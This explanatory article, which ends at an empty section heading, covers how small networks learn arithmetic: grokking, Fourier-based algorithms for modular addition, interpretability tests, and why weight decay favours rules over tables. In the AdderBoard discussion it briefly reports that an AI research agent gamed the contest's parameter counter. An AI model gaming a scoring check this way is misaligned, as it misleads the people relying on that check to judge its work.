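# Why neural networks may learn compact algorithms for arithmetic

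## What is the difference between learning an algorithm and memorising a table?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers step by step until the function gives the right outputs on a set of examples. When the examples are sums, the trained network may have stored each answer separately, or it may calculate the answers by a procedure that also works for sums outside those examples. Arithmetic is convenient for studying which of these happens because we know the correct rule and can compare the network with it. Nobody can write down the rule for most of what networks learn, such as writing prose or recognising faces.

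One way to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99 is to look up the answer in a table with an entry for every ordered pair, which takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. The other is the school method, in which we add the ones digits, write the last digit of the result, carry a 1 if the result reached ten, and then do the same with the tens. The school method also needs a table, but only of 200 cases, because each of the 10 × 10 pairs of digits can occur with or without an incoming carry. The same 200 cases are enough to add numbers of up to ten digits, for which a full table would need 10²⁰ entries.

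So an algorithm can contain stored answers. The digit table differs from a table of full sums because its entries are reused. The single entry for 6 + 9 serves all 100 pairs whose ones digits are 6 and 9. Large language models also combine memorised answers with a procedure. In a 2025 report on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They found that it uses a memorised table of one-digit sums within a larger procedure that differs from the one taught in schools.

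A network's memorising circuit is the part that stores training answers case by case and fails on other cases. A generalising circuit computes answers by a rule that also works on unseen cases. If training uses 3,000 of the 10,000 pairs, both circuits can get all 3,000 right, and their answers differ only on the other 7,000. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a small example using addition modulo 5, where only the remainder after division by 5 counts. A table that holds 1+2=3, 1+4=0 and 3+4=2 gets those three training examples right, as the rule does, but it has no answer for 2+4, for which the rule gives 1.

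### What training adjusts

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and most of them are weights, which multiply one internal quantity before adding it to another. For the sums above, a network can output one score, or logit, for each possible answer from 0 to 198. A standard formula turns the scores $z$ into probabilities, and the loss measures how little probability the right answer $y$ received:

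$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log p_y .$$

Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the average loss on the training examples, then moves every weight a little in that direction. It repeats this thousands of times. Researchers hold some examples out of training and measure the network's accuracy on them to see whether it can do more than reproduce memorised answers.

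Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if its size helps lower the loss. Roughly, training minimises the loss plus $\lambda \sum_i w_i^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. Two circuits with equal training loss can differ in this extra term, so weight decay is a plausible reason for a network to end up with the algorithm rather than the table. In some runs the network learns the algorithm only long after it has fitted its training examples, a pattern known as grokking.

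### The sum as a piece of text

Language models and many of the small networks in this field are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. For each token it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, which each layer adds to in turn. In Zhao's simplified account, each layer adds the outputs of attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) to the vector, and the earlier contents stay in the sum. Attention copies information from other tokens, and in language models only from earlier ones. The MLP consists of neurons that work on one token's vector at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero, and writes the result back to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts each vector into scores for possible next tokens.

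This split between attention and neurons suits addition, because attention can bring the 6 of 36 and the 9 of 59 to the same position, where neurons can then combine them.

Next-token prediction trains a model to guess each piece of text from the pieces before it. If every character of "36+59=95" is one token, the model makes eight predictions:

| Text so far | Next token | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
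| (start) | 3 | nothing, the number is arbitrary |
| 3 | 6 | nothing |
| 36 | + | the usual format of a sum |
| 36+ | 5 | nothing |
| 36+5 | 9 | nothing |
| 36+59 | = | the usual format |
| 36+59= | 9 | 3 + 5, plus the carry from 6 + 9 |
| 36+59=9 | 5 | 6 + 9 |

Only the last two rows involve arithmetic, and the first of them is harder. The model writes the tens digit first, so it has to work out that 6 + 9 is more than ten before it writes the ones digit. That carry is an intermediate result, a value the model needs to get the answer. Many language models split numbers into larger pieces and treat 95 as one token, so they need to have the whole sum ready at the equals sign.

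Experiments on small models often leave unpredictable tokens out of the training loss. The addition model in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, was trained by next-token prediction, with every token before the equals sign left out of the loss. Ordinary training on text includes those tokens, and gives predicting an arbitrary digit in the problem as much weight as predicting a digit in the answer.

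### Three meanings of "compact"

The 200-case procedure is smaller than the 10,000-entry table, but its compactness may not explain why training finds it. "Compact" has at least three meanings here, and a solution can be compact in one sense but not in another.

The easiest kind of compactness to picture is a small number of parameters. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest, the AdderBoard, for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 percent accuracy. In one version of the leaderboard, the smallest trained network had 62 parameters and the smallest with hand-set weights had 10. A hand-built network proves only that the architecture can represent addition, and gradient descent may never find those weights. In October 2026, *Infinity Machine* reported a 5-parameter design that an AI research agent produced in eight minutes and that passed all 10,010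 test sums. In its next session, the agent gamed the parameter counter. The total also depends on which numbers count as parameters. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a hand-built adder whose designer puts it at 95 parameters if every non-zero number counts, and at 36 if identity matrices do not.

A network can also have more parameters than its algorithm needs. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 3,216 parameters to add modulo 67, and found that it used the same algorithm they could build with 20 parameters.

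A network can have few parameters without having small weights. The 36-parameter adder's weights are far from small. It uses very large scores and needs double-precision numbers, and its designer doubts that training could reach it, partly because such scores would make training unstable. Keeping weights small can also mean using more parameters. If one weight of 1 carries a signal, its square is 1, but ten weights of 0.1 that carry the same signal in parallel have squares that add up to only 0.1. The usual squared weight decay therefore favours spreading a job over many parameters, and Pearce and colleagues saw it produce redundant neurons on a simple task.

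Solutions can also be compared by description length, the number of bits it takes to write them down. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) sets out two standard ideas. Under minimum description length, the best model minimises the length of its own description plus the length of the data's description given the model. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates an object. For a function, it doesn't depend on how the function is computed, so a complete table of the 10,000 sums has exactly the same Kolmogorov complexity as the school method. An incomplete table has a different complexity. For example, a network that is right on 3,000 randomly chosen pairs and answers 0 everywhere else computes a function that depends on which pairs were chosen, and specifying them takes about 8,800 bits.

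Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, show how much description length can differ from the size of the weights. The number 0.1 is simple because it is 1/10, while the smaller number 0.02234 is 1117/50,000 and takes longer to write. In principle, a single weight with enough decimal places could encode an entire training set. They also took recurrent networks that solved small formal languages perfectly and let an evolutionary search modify them under different penalties. On strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, the network stayed at its original 139 bits under a penalty on description length, but grew to 600 bits under a penalty on squared weights, with a test loss 11.4 percent above the optimum. When the search could change only the weights, the loss on this task stayed within 0.1 percent of the optimum,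 though the description still grew to 268 bits. Much of the damage in the first case therefore came from the freedom to add new parts, which ordinary training does not have.

A theorem says when small weights and short descriptions do go together. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers networks that apply the same layer over and over, with unlimited memory, and whose weights must be multiples of a fixed step $\delta$. For a function $f$ with Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$, the smallest possible sum of squared weights satisfies

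$$\min_\theta \frac{\|\theta\|_2^2}{\delta^2} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

meaning that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. The fixed step closes the loophole of the single endless weight. Any weight other than zero now costs at least $\delta^2$, so a small total leaves room for only a few of them, and a few weights take few bits to list. In the other direction, Musat stores a program in the pattern of which weights are zero. The result concerns the best network that exists, and leaves open whether gradient descent gets anywhere near it. An ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers falls outside it.

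### Telling the two apart inside a network

The usual first test is accuracy on held-out examples. For numbers up to 99, a researcher can try all 10,000 pairs, but for ten-digit numbers only a sample is possible, and a sample can miss rare errors. An adder that lost a carry only when it had to travel from the ones column through all nine columns above would fail on fewer than one in a billion random pairs. The AdderBoard adds ten edge cases, including long carries, for this sort of reason. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) prove in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* that the problem is general. A transformer with one spare attention head and six spare coordinates in its residual stream has room to recognise one particular pattern in $t$ input bits and answer wrongly there. There are $2^t$ such patterns, so a tester who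 sees only inputs and outputs must check at least one case of each to rule out all these errors.

Other methods look inside the network. For example, researchers can train a probe, a simple model that is often a weighted sum, to read a value such as the carry from the residual stream. If the probe succeeds, the value is present there, but the network may not use it.

Patching tests for use. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the steps, which carry over directly to sums. Run the model on "36+59=" and save its internal state. Run it again on "36+51=", where the answer is 87, but overwrite one piece of the state, such as the vector at one token in one layer, with the saved piece. If the model's answer moves from 87 towards 95, that piece held information about what distinguishes the two sums. With $m$ for the score of 95 minus the score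 of 87, a common measure is

$$\rho = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{51}}{m_{59} - m_{51}},$$

which is near 1 if the patch carries the whole difference and near 0 if it carries none. The finding holds for the prompts in the experiment and for what differs between them. Both prompts here contain 36, so this pair says nothing about where the model keeps the first number.

In ablation, researchers remove part of a network by setting it to zero or to its average value, then check what stops working. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers removed the generalising circuit from a network trained on modular addition to measure how well it would perform by memorisation alone. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ablation can understate a part's importance because other parts sometimes take over its work.

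Analyses of a network's internals can also make a memorised table look like an algorithm. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) demonstrates this with addition modulo 113. A lookup table of 3,830 training pairs got 0.88 percent of the 8,939 held-out pairs right, no better than guessing. Its score rose to 100 percent after a filter was applied to isolate the part of the output that depends only on the sum. The filter itself did the addition, because it averages the outputs for all pairs with the same sum. The table held about 34 pairs for each sum, so every unseen pair received their stored answer. Claims that a network has found an algorithm are therefore most convincing when the unaided network gets unseen sums right and interventions on the supposed algorithm change its answers as predicted.

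With those tools, researchers have asked whether training tends to produce a procedure rather than a table when both fit the training examples equally well. They have also asked whether a model trained to predict text one token at a time learns to compute intermediate results, such as A+B on the way to A+B+C, that it may not need for predicting the next token.

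## What algorithm do small networks find for modular addition?

Small networks trained on modular addition usually learn to place each number on several circles and add numbers by adding their angles. In modular addition, sums start again from 0 when they reach a fixed number p, the modulus. On a clock face, p is 12, so 8 + 6 = 2. The task has no carries and is small enough to test every case. For p = 113, the full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries.

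### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on addition, division and other operations modulo 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol with no digits, so it could learn what a symbol stood for only from the equations it appeared in. The researchers trained it on a random share of all possible equations and tested it on the rest.

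Their best-known run used division, with half of the equations for training. Accuracy on the training equations was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out equations barely rose until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. They named this late jump grokking. They left out weight decay to show how late generalisation can start.

Delays were typically long when the training set was close to the smallest one from which the network generalised at all. With more data, the two accuracy curves rose almost together. For one task, combining rearrangements of five objects, removing 1 percent of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent when the training share was around 25 to 30 percent. Addition tended to need less data than subtraction, perhaps because a transformer can easily ignore the order of its inputs. On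 x³ + xy² + y, the network only memorised, even when trained on 95 percent of the table.

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it for handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though the effect was weaker than in arithmetic and needed a slightly unusual set-up.

Power and colleagues found one hint of what a network trained on modular addition had learned. When they plotted its output weights and connected each number to the number 8 higher, the numbers formed a ring.

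### Addition by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains where such a ring comes from. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113. It soon fitted the training pairs, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training set.

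The network starts by turning each number $a$ into a cosine and a sine,

$$\cos(w_k a),\ \sin(w_k a), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

These are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Adding 1 to the number moves the point by $k/p$ of a full turn, where the whole number $k$ is the frequency. The network computes these coordinates for several frequencies, and together they are the number's Fourier features. This network relied on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

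Attention and the neurons then multiply the features of the two inputs to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle. If $\theta_a = w_k a$ and $\theta_b = w_k b$ are the angles of the two inputs, the school formulas for adding angles give

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,$$
$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

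Finally, the output weights compare this angle with the angle of every candidate answer $c$ and add up the results over the frequencies:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ or differs from it by a multiple of $p$. The network never has to subtract $p$, because a full turn brings the point back to where it was.

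For 8 + 6 modulo 12, frequency 1 puts 8 at 240° and 6 at 180°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. The angle-addition formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which is the point at 60°, the position of 2.

### Why one frequency is too few

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer, 2, scores highest at 1.00, but its neighbours 1 and 3 both score 0.87. The margin, or the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one, is only 0.13. Frequency 5 moves the point by 150° for every 1 added, so neighbours on the first circle are far apart on this one.

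| Candidate answers | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 and 11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 and 10 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 7 and 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

With both frequencies, the right answer scores 2.00 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 0 and 4, score 1.00. The margin is now 1.00, up from 0.13. Part of the increase comes from adding a second cosine, but the margin is still 0.50 when both cosines are halved.

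The gain is much larger for p = 113. On a single circle, the closest wrong answer scores 0.9985, only about 0.0015 below the right answer. To make the right answer a thousand times as probable as that wrong one, the network would have to multiply its cosine by about 4,500. The five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found, taken at equal strength, give the right answer a score of 5.00 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 2.59, so a multiplier of about 3 is enough.

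McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove how slowly the required number of frequencies grows. Suppose the network uses $m$ frequencies drawn at random, all at equal strength, for a modulus $n$. The margin exceeds $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

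With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, four frequencies are enough for n = 113 and twelve for n = 1,000,000. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks rarely used a single frequency, and did so only at the edge of the range of training settings tested.

### Checking the algorithm by ablation

Nanda and colleagues replaced or deleted parts of one trained network to test whether the formulas above describe it. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The output weights drew almost entirely on ten combinations of the neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

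| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten combinations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of neuron activity that vary with a + b at the five frequencies | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Delete the ten combinations and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Giving every answer the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so the network did worse than guessing without those ten combinations. The researchers also deleted frequencies from the final scores one at a time. Deleting any of the five raised the loss significantly, but deleting any of the other 51 did no harm.

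The improvement to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ in the table is weak evidence by itself, because keeping only what varies with a + b is the kind of filter that made a lookup table score 100 percent. The main evidence is that the unaltered network already got nearly all unseen pairs right and that some deletions ruined its performance.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still names trigonometric identities as the algorithm in grokked networks. Later work has disputed only how the network multiplies.

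### Clock and pizza

Attention can multiply because it scales what it copies from one token by a weight that depends on the tokens. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) held that weight constant and trained a transformer on addition modulo 59. It still reached perfect accuracy, using what looked like a different algorithm. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza.

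A pizza network averages the two points on the circle. For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the points at 240° and 180° have a midpoint in the direction of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is 60° after a full turn, the position of 2. Doubling also settles an ambiguity, since the midpoint can lie on either side of the centre and two opposite directions become the same after doubling. The network can double an angle without multiplying its inputs, because

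$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t,$$

and two neurons that replace negative values with zero can together compute an absolute value.

This shortcut has a cost. The midpoint lies at a distance $|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$ from the centre, and the scores shrink with it:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } |\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

When the two numbers sit opposite each other, as 8 and 2 do on a clock face, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The sums 8 + 2 and 9 + 3 therefore have the same midpoint but different answers. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but many come close. Other frequencies make up for this, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 percent, and with three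 circles it was 91.4 percent. The network with ordinary attention scored 100 percent with three. The pizza formula also explained about 99 percent of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75 percent for the clock formula.

They then varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept. Networks that kept little learned the pizza algorithm and those that kept most of it learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp change between. In wider networks, the change came at a higher share of attention.

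These comparisons cover only networks whose number embeddings, the vectors that represent the input symbols, formed clean circles. Under the study's strict test, 34 percent of the one-layer transformers met this condition, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. In others, the embeddings lay along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left these cases for later work.

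### Are they the same algorithm?

McCracken and colleagues studied neurons instead of embeddings, across networks with one to four layers and many training settings. In the first layer of both clock and pizza networks, a neuron's value before its nonlinear step is well described by the sum of two waves of the same frequency, one for each of the inputs a and b. Nanda and colleagues had described neurons with products of waves. In most of the networks, McCracken and colleagues could replace the neurons with fitted waves and keep 100 percent accuracy. In the later layers of transformers, the fit also required waves in a + b.

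McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us split addition modulo 12 into addition modulo 3 and addition modulo 4. The sum 8 + 6 leaves remainder 2 in both cases, and 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that does. Frequency 4 distinguishes numbers only by their remainder modulo 3, and frequency 3 only by their remainder modulo 4. A prime such as 113 has no factors except 1 and itself, so no frequency sorts the numbers into exact classes, but a frequency can still sort them roughly. In the table for 8 + 6, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 score 0.87 or more at frequency 1, and the numbers 2, 7 and 9 do so at frequency 5. Only 2 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues call such groups approximate cosets, and their algorithm finds the answer where the groups overlap.

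This account covers many networks because it requires only that a network combine enough waves of different frequencies to single out the answer. By design, it leaves open how the network computes the waves. The clock and pizza algorithms both already fit this description. For the modulus 66, all the architectures favoured frequencies that give exact classes, which is more specific support for the comparison with remainders.

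In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and dispute that the clock occurs at all. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, more than 99 percent of the variation in the neurons' inputs lay in two dimensions, and the points filled a disc, as midpoints do. A true clock would give only the rim. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern, with or without trainable attention. Only a design that fed the two numbers in side by side, without adding their vectors, produced a torus instead, which becomes the disc when flattened. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise from ordinary training.

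That is good evidence about what enters the neurons, but Zhong and colleagues had also measured the final scores, which did differ between the networks. On a scale where 0 means that the right answer's score depends only on the distance between a and b, their pizza network was at 0.17 and their clock network at 0.85. So the two kinds of network seem to start the same way but differ in how completely they remove the effect of that distance.

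### How neurons multiply by adding

If neurons receive only sums of waves, the product has to come from their nonlinear step. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, show how this works in a network with a single layer of 512 neurons and p = 23. Each neuron has one frequency and a phase $\phi$, which sets where its wave starts. The algebra is simplest if the neuron squares its input:

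$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = \cos^2 A + \cos^2 B + \cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B),$$

with $A = w_k a + \phi$ and $B = w_k b + \phi$. The term $\cos(A+B)$ is a wave in the sum $a+b$ with phase $2\phi$. In the trained network, the weights from each neuron to the answers also formed a wave with phase $2\phi$, which is what it takes to turn this term into $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$.

A single neuron also contributes terms that depend on its own phase. If the phases of many neurons are spread evenly around the circle, those terms cancel, and the average per neuron is

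$$\tfrac12\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) + \tfrac14\cos(w_k(2a-c)) + \tfrac14\cos(w_k(2b-c)).$$

The last two terms favour wrong answers. For 8 + 6 modulo 23, the network gives 14 the highest score but also raises the scores of 16, which is 8 + 8, and 12, which is 6 + 6, by half as much. Training makes the scores large enough that the right answer gets nearly all the probability. These two errors are another form of the pizza algorithm's weakness, because the three terms add up to $\cos^2(w_k(a-b)/2)\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$.

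Real networks rarely square their inputs, so He et al. took a network trained with the usual activation function, ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and swapped in other functions after training. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent when the new function squared its input or took the absolute value, but fell to about 4 percent, no better than guessing, when it cubed the input or left it unchanged. Squares and absolute values are the same for x and −x, and this symmetric part of the activation function does the multiplying.

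### How training selects the frequencies

There is nothing special about 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For a prime modulus, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other, so none is better suited to addition. He and colleagues trace the choice to the random weights a network starts with. Each neuron begins with a small amount of every frequency. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of one frequency in the neuron's input weights, $\beta$ its strength in the output weights, and $D$ the gap between the output phase and twice the input phase. While all weights are small,

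$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D.$$

Each frequency grows independently of the others. It grows faster the stronger it is and the better its phases line up, and training also pulls the phases into line, so small initial advantages become large. In these equations, if two frequencies are perfectly aligned and one starts 20 percent stronger, the weaker has grown less than sixfold by the time the stronger has grown a hundredfold. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random initialisation decides which frequency dominates each neuron. The derivation assumes squaring neurons, very small initial weights and training on all 529 pairs, so it explains which waves form when there are no unseen pairs to generalise to. In a separate run with a quarter of the pairs held out, they saw frequencies grow similarly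 while the network was still memorising, but with extra components that weight decay later removed.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that this analysis assumes waves are the right pieces when it splits the weights into them. They instead derive the waves from the training data. If we fix a = 3, the table pairs every b with the answer three places further on, and each value of a gives a different shift. A shifted wave is still a wave of the same frequency. So early in training, when the statistics of these pairings dominate the gradient, each frequency in one set of weights affects only the same frequency in the others.

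The same reasoning predicts that a network will learn different patterns for XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit. With one input fixed, XOR flips bits of the other input instead of shifting its position. The patterns that keep their form under every flip are the Hadamard functions, which take only the values +1 and −1. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on XOR with 64 numbers, its growing neurons developed Hadamard patterns. This result supports the reasoning more strongly than another fit to modular addition would, because researchers already knew which patterns to look for there.

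Their test of which frequency becomes dominant was much smaller. They ran the simplified equations and a real network with 50 neurons and p = 7 from the same starting weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93 percent of those. With only three frequencies to choose from, random guesses would be right about a third of the time. The approximation holds for the dominant part of the gradient in a particular phase of training, and they don't claim it describes the whole run.

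### In what sense the solution is compact

The algorithm can be described with a formula and a handful of frequencies instead of a table of 12,769 entries. In Nanda and colleagues' network, ten numbers contain all the information about a sum that the output weights use.

These networks have far more parameters than the table has entries. The dimensions of that transformer imply roughly 227,000 parameters, about 18 per entry. He and colleagues' network has 23,552 weights for a table of 529 entries. Much of this excess is useful, because the unwanted terms cancel only when many neurons with different phases share a frequency. When He and colleagues compared ways of using a fixed number of neurons, spreading them over all frequencies and phases gave the largest margin.

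Training doesn't reliably keep the number of frequencies low either. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding used every available frequency, about n/2 of them. Adding an embedding or a second layer cut this to a handful, and they say they don't know why. A network doesn't need all these frequencies, but using them gives the largest possible margin, meaning the most separation between answers for weights of a given size.

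Compactness in the sense of small weights fits the evidence best. In Nanda and colleagues' run, the sum of squared weights fell while the rotation algorithm was forming, and fell most sharply around when accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

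## Why does weight decay favour the algorithm over the table?

A memorising circuit can answer every training example correctly, so training accuracy can't explain why a network goes on to learn a rule. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to weight decay. Given enough examples, a generalising circuit can produce the same scores as a memorising one with smaller weights, so weight decay strengthens the generalising circuit and weakens the memorising one. The network memorises first because the generalising circuit is slower to learn.

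### What each circuit costs

After a network gets every example right, the loss keeps falling as the right answer's score moves further ahead of the others, so gradient descent keeps pushing the scores apart, usually by making weights larger. Weight decay shrinks the weights. The point where these two effects balance depends on what Varma and colleagues call a circuit's efficiency, meaning how large a score it produces for a given weight norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights).

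Efficiency can determine whether a network learns a rule or a table. As a made-up example, suppose the network needs a margin of 10 on its training examples. Each unit of squared norm adds 0.5 to the margin if it goes into the rule, and 1000/D if it goes into the table, where D is the number of training examples.

| Training examples (D) | Squared norm for the table | Squared norm for the rule |
|---|---|---|
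| 1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 20 |

A table needs more weight norm as the training set grows because it has to store each new example. The rule always gives the right answer to a new example, so a network that has learned it can keep its weights as they are. A network that relies on a table almost always gets the new example wrong, and has to increase its norm to fit it.

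Varma and colleagues define the critical dataset size as the number of examples at which the two circuits are equally efficient. In the invented example it is 2,000. With fewer examples, weight decay favours the table, even though a rule exists. The strength of the decay shouldn't change the critical size, because doubling the decay doubles the penalty on both circuits. Some tasks may have too few possible inputs to reach the critical size.

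### One winner or a mix

A network doesn't have to choose one circuit, since it can add the scores of both. Varma and colleagues model this by giving each circuit $C_i$ a strength $w_i$ and minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\Big(\sum_i w_i C_i\Big) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i \big(w_i^{1/\kappa} P_i\big)^2 .$$

Here $P_i$ is the circuit's norm at strength 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of weight decay. Multiplying all of a circuit's weights by $c$ multiplies its scores by $c^\kappa$. The model assumes that all the circuits give the same scores on the training examples at strength 1, so they differ only in their norms $P_i$.

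In a product of two layers, $\kappa$ is 2. Doubling every weight quadruples both the scores and the squared norm, so each extra unit of margin adds the same amount to the squared norm. With 4,000 examples in the invented case, a unit of margin adds 2 if it comes from the rule and 4 if it comes from the table. Shifting margin from the table to the rule therefore reduces the norm, and the network with the smallest norm for a given margin uses only the rule. Varma and colleagues prove that the most efficient circuit supplies all of the margin whenever $\kappa$ is 2 or more.

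If scores grow only in proportion to the norm, $\kappa$ is 1 and a mix of the rule and the table has a lower penalty than either alone. The penalty on a circuit then rises with the square of the margin it supplies, so a small contribution from the table adds very little. Suppose the full margin of 10 still carries a penalty of 20 from the rule alone and 40 from the table alone. Getting 6.7 from the rule and 3.3 from the table reduces the total to about 8.9 + 4.4 = 13.3. In general, for $\kappa$ below 2, the best strengths are proportional to $P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$, so every circuit gets some share and the more efficient ones get more.

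Varma and colleagues also simulated training with two fixed lookup tables, one correct everywhere and the other confidently wrong on the test examples. Test loss fell after a delay when the correct table needed smaller weights to produce equally confident outputs but grew more slowly at first. It never fell when the correct table needed larger weights than the other, and it fell at once when both could grow equally fast. The first combination is therefore enough to produce grokking, but the simulation can't show that it occurs in real networks, because the researchers built both tables in by hand.

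### Four predictions

The theory led Varma and colleagues to four predictions, which they tested mainly on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113:

1. With more training examples, a memorising circuit needs a larger norm to reach the same score, while a generalising circuit needs the same norm as before.
2. A network that has grokked will lose its accuracy on unseen cases if training continues on too few examples, with a sharp change around the critical size. They call this ungrokking.
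3. The accuracy left after ungrokking doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay.
4. Near the critical size, some networks may show a late rise to middling accuracy, which they call semi-grokking. The theory allows this but doesn't require it.

To measure how large the weights must be for memorising, they trained networks on random answers, which leave no rule to learn. For the generalising circuit, they used networks that had trained on many examples and produced their scores almost entirely with the rotation algorithm. The results matched the first prediction, but the weight size needed varied widely between runs, and some memorising circuits were more efficient than some generalising ones. Random answers may also overstate the weight size needed to store real sums, since a table of real sums can use one entry for both 3 + 8 and 8 + 3.

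In the ungrokking experiments, networks that had learned the whole addition table perfectly continued training on only a small part of it. Their accuracy on the remaining sums stayed high if that part was large enough and fell to nearly zero if it was too small. Changing the strength of weight decay barely changed how accuracy depended on the size of that part. The same was true for most of the nine other tasks tested.

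This is the most persuasive of the results. The network had already learned the rule, and the smaller training set contained nothing that contradicted it, so the difficulty of finding the rule cannot by itself explain why the network lost it.

The evidence for semi-grokking is weaker. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six ended with clearly middling accuracy. One run shown in detail reached 83 percent. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. Varma and colleagues suspect that these networks found a series of generalising circuits, each more efficient and slower to learn than the last. If so, middling accuracy could come from a poor version of the rule or from a balance between rule and table.

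The critical size is also less definite than the invented example suggests. One network trained from scratch on around 2,000 examples reached about 70 percent accuracy on unseen sums. Networks that started with the rule and then lost part of it ended at about the same accuracy when trained on 800 to 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept" because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

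### Gradual change behind the sudden jump

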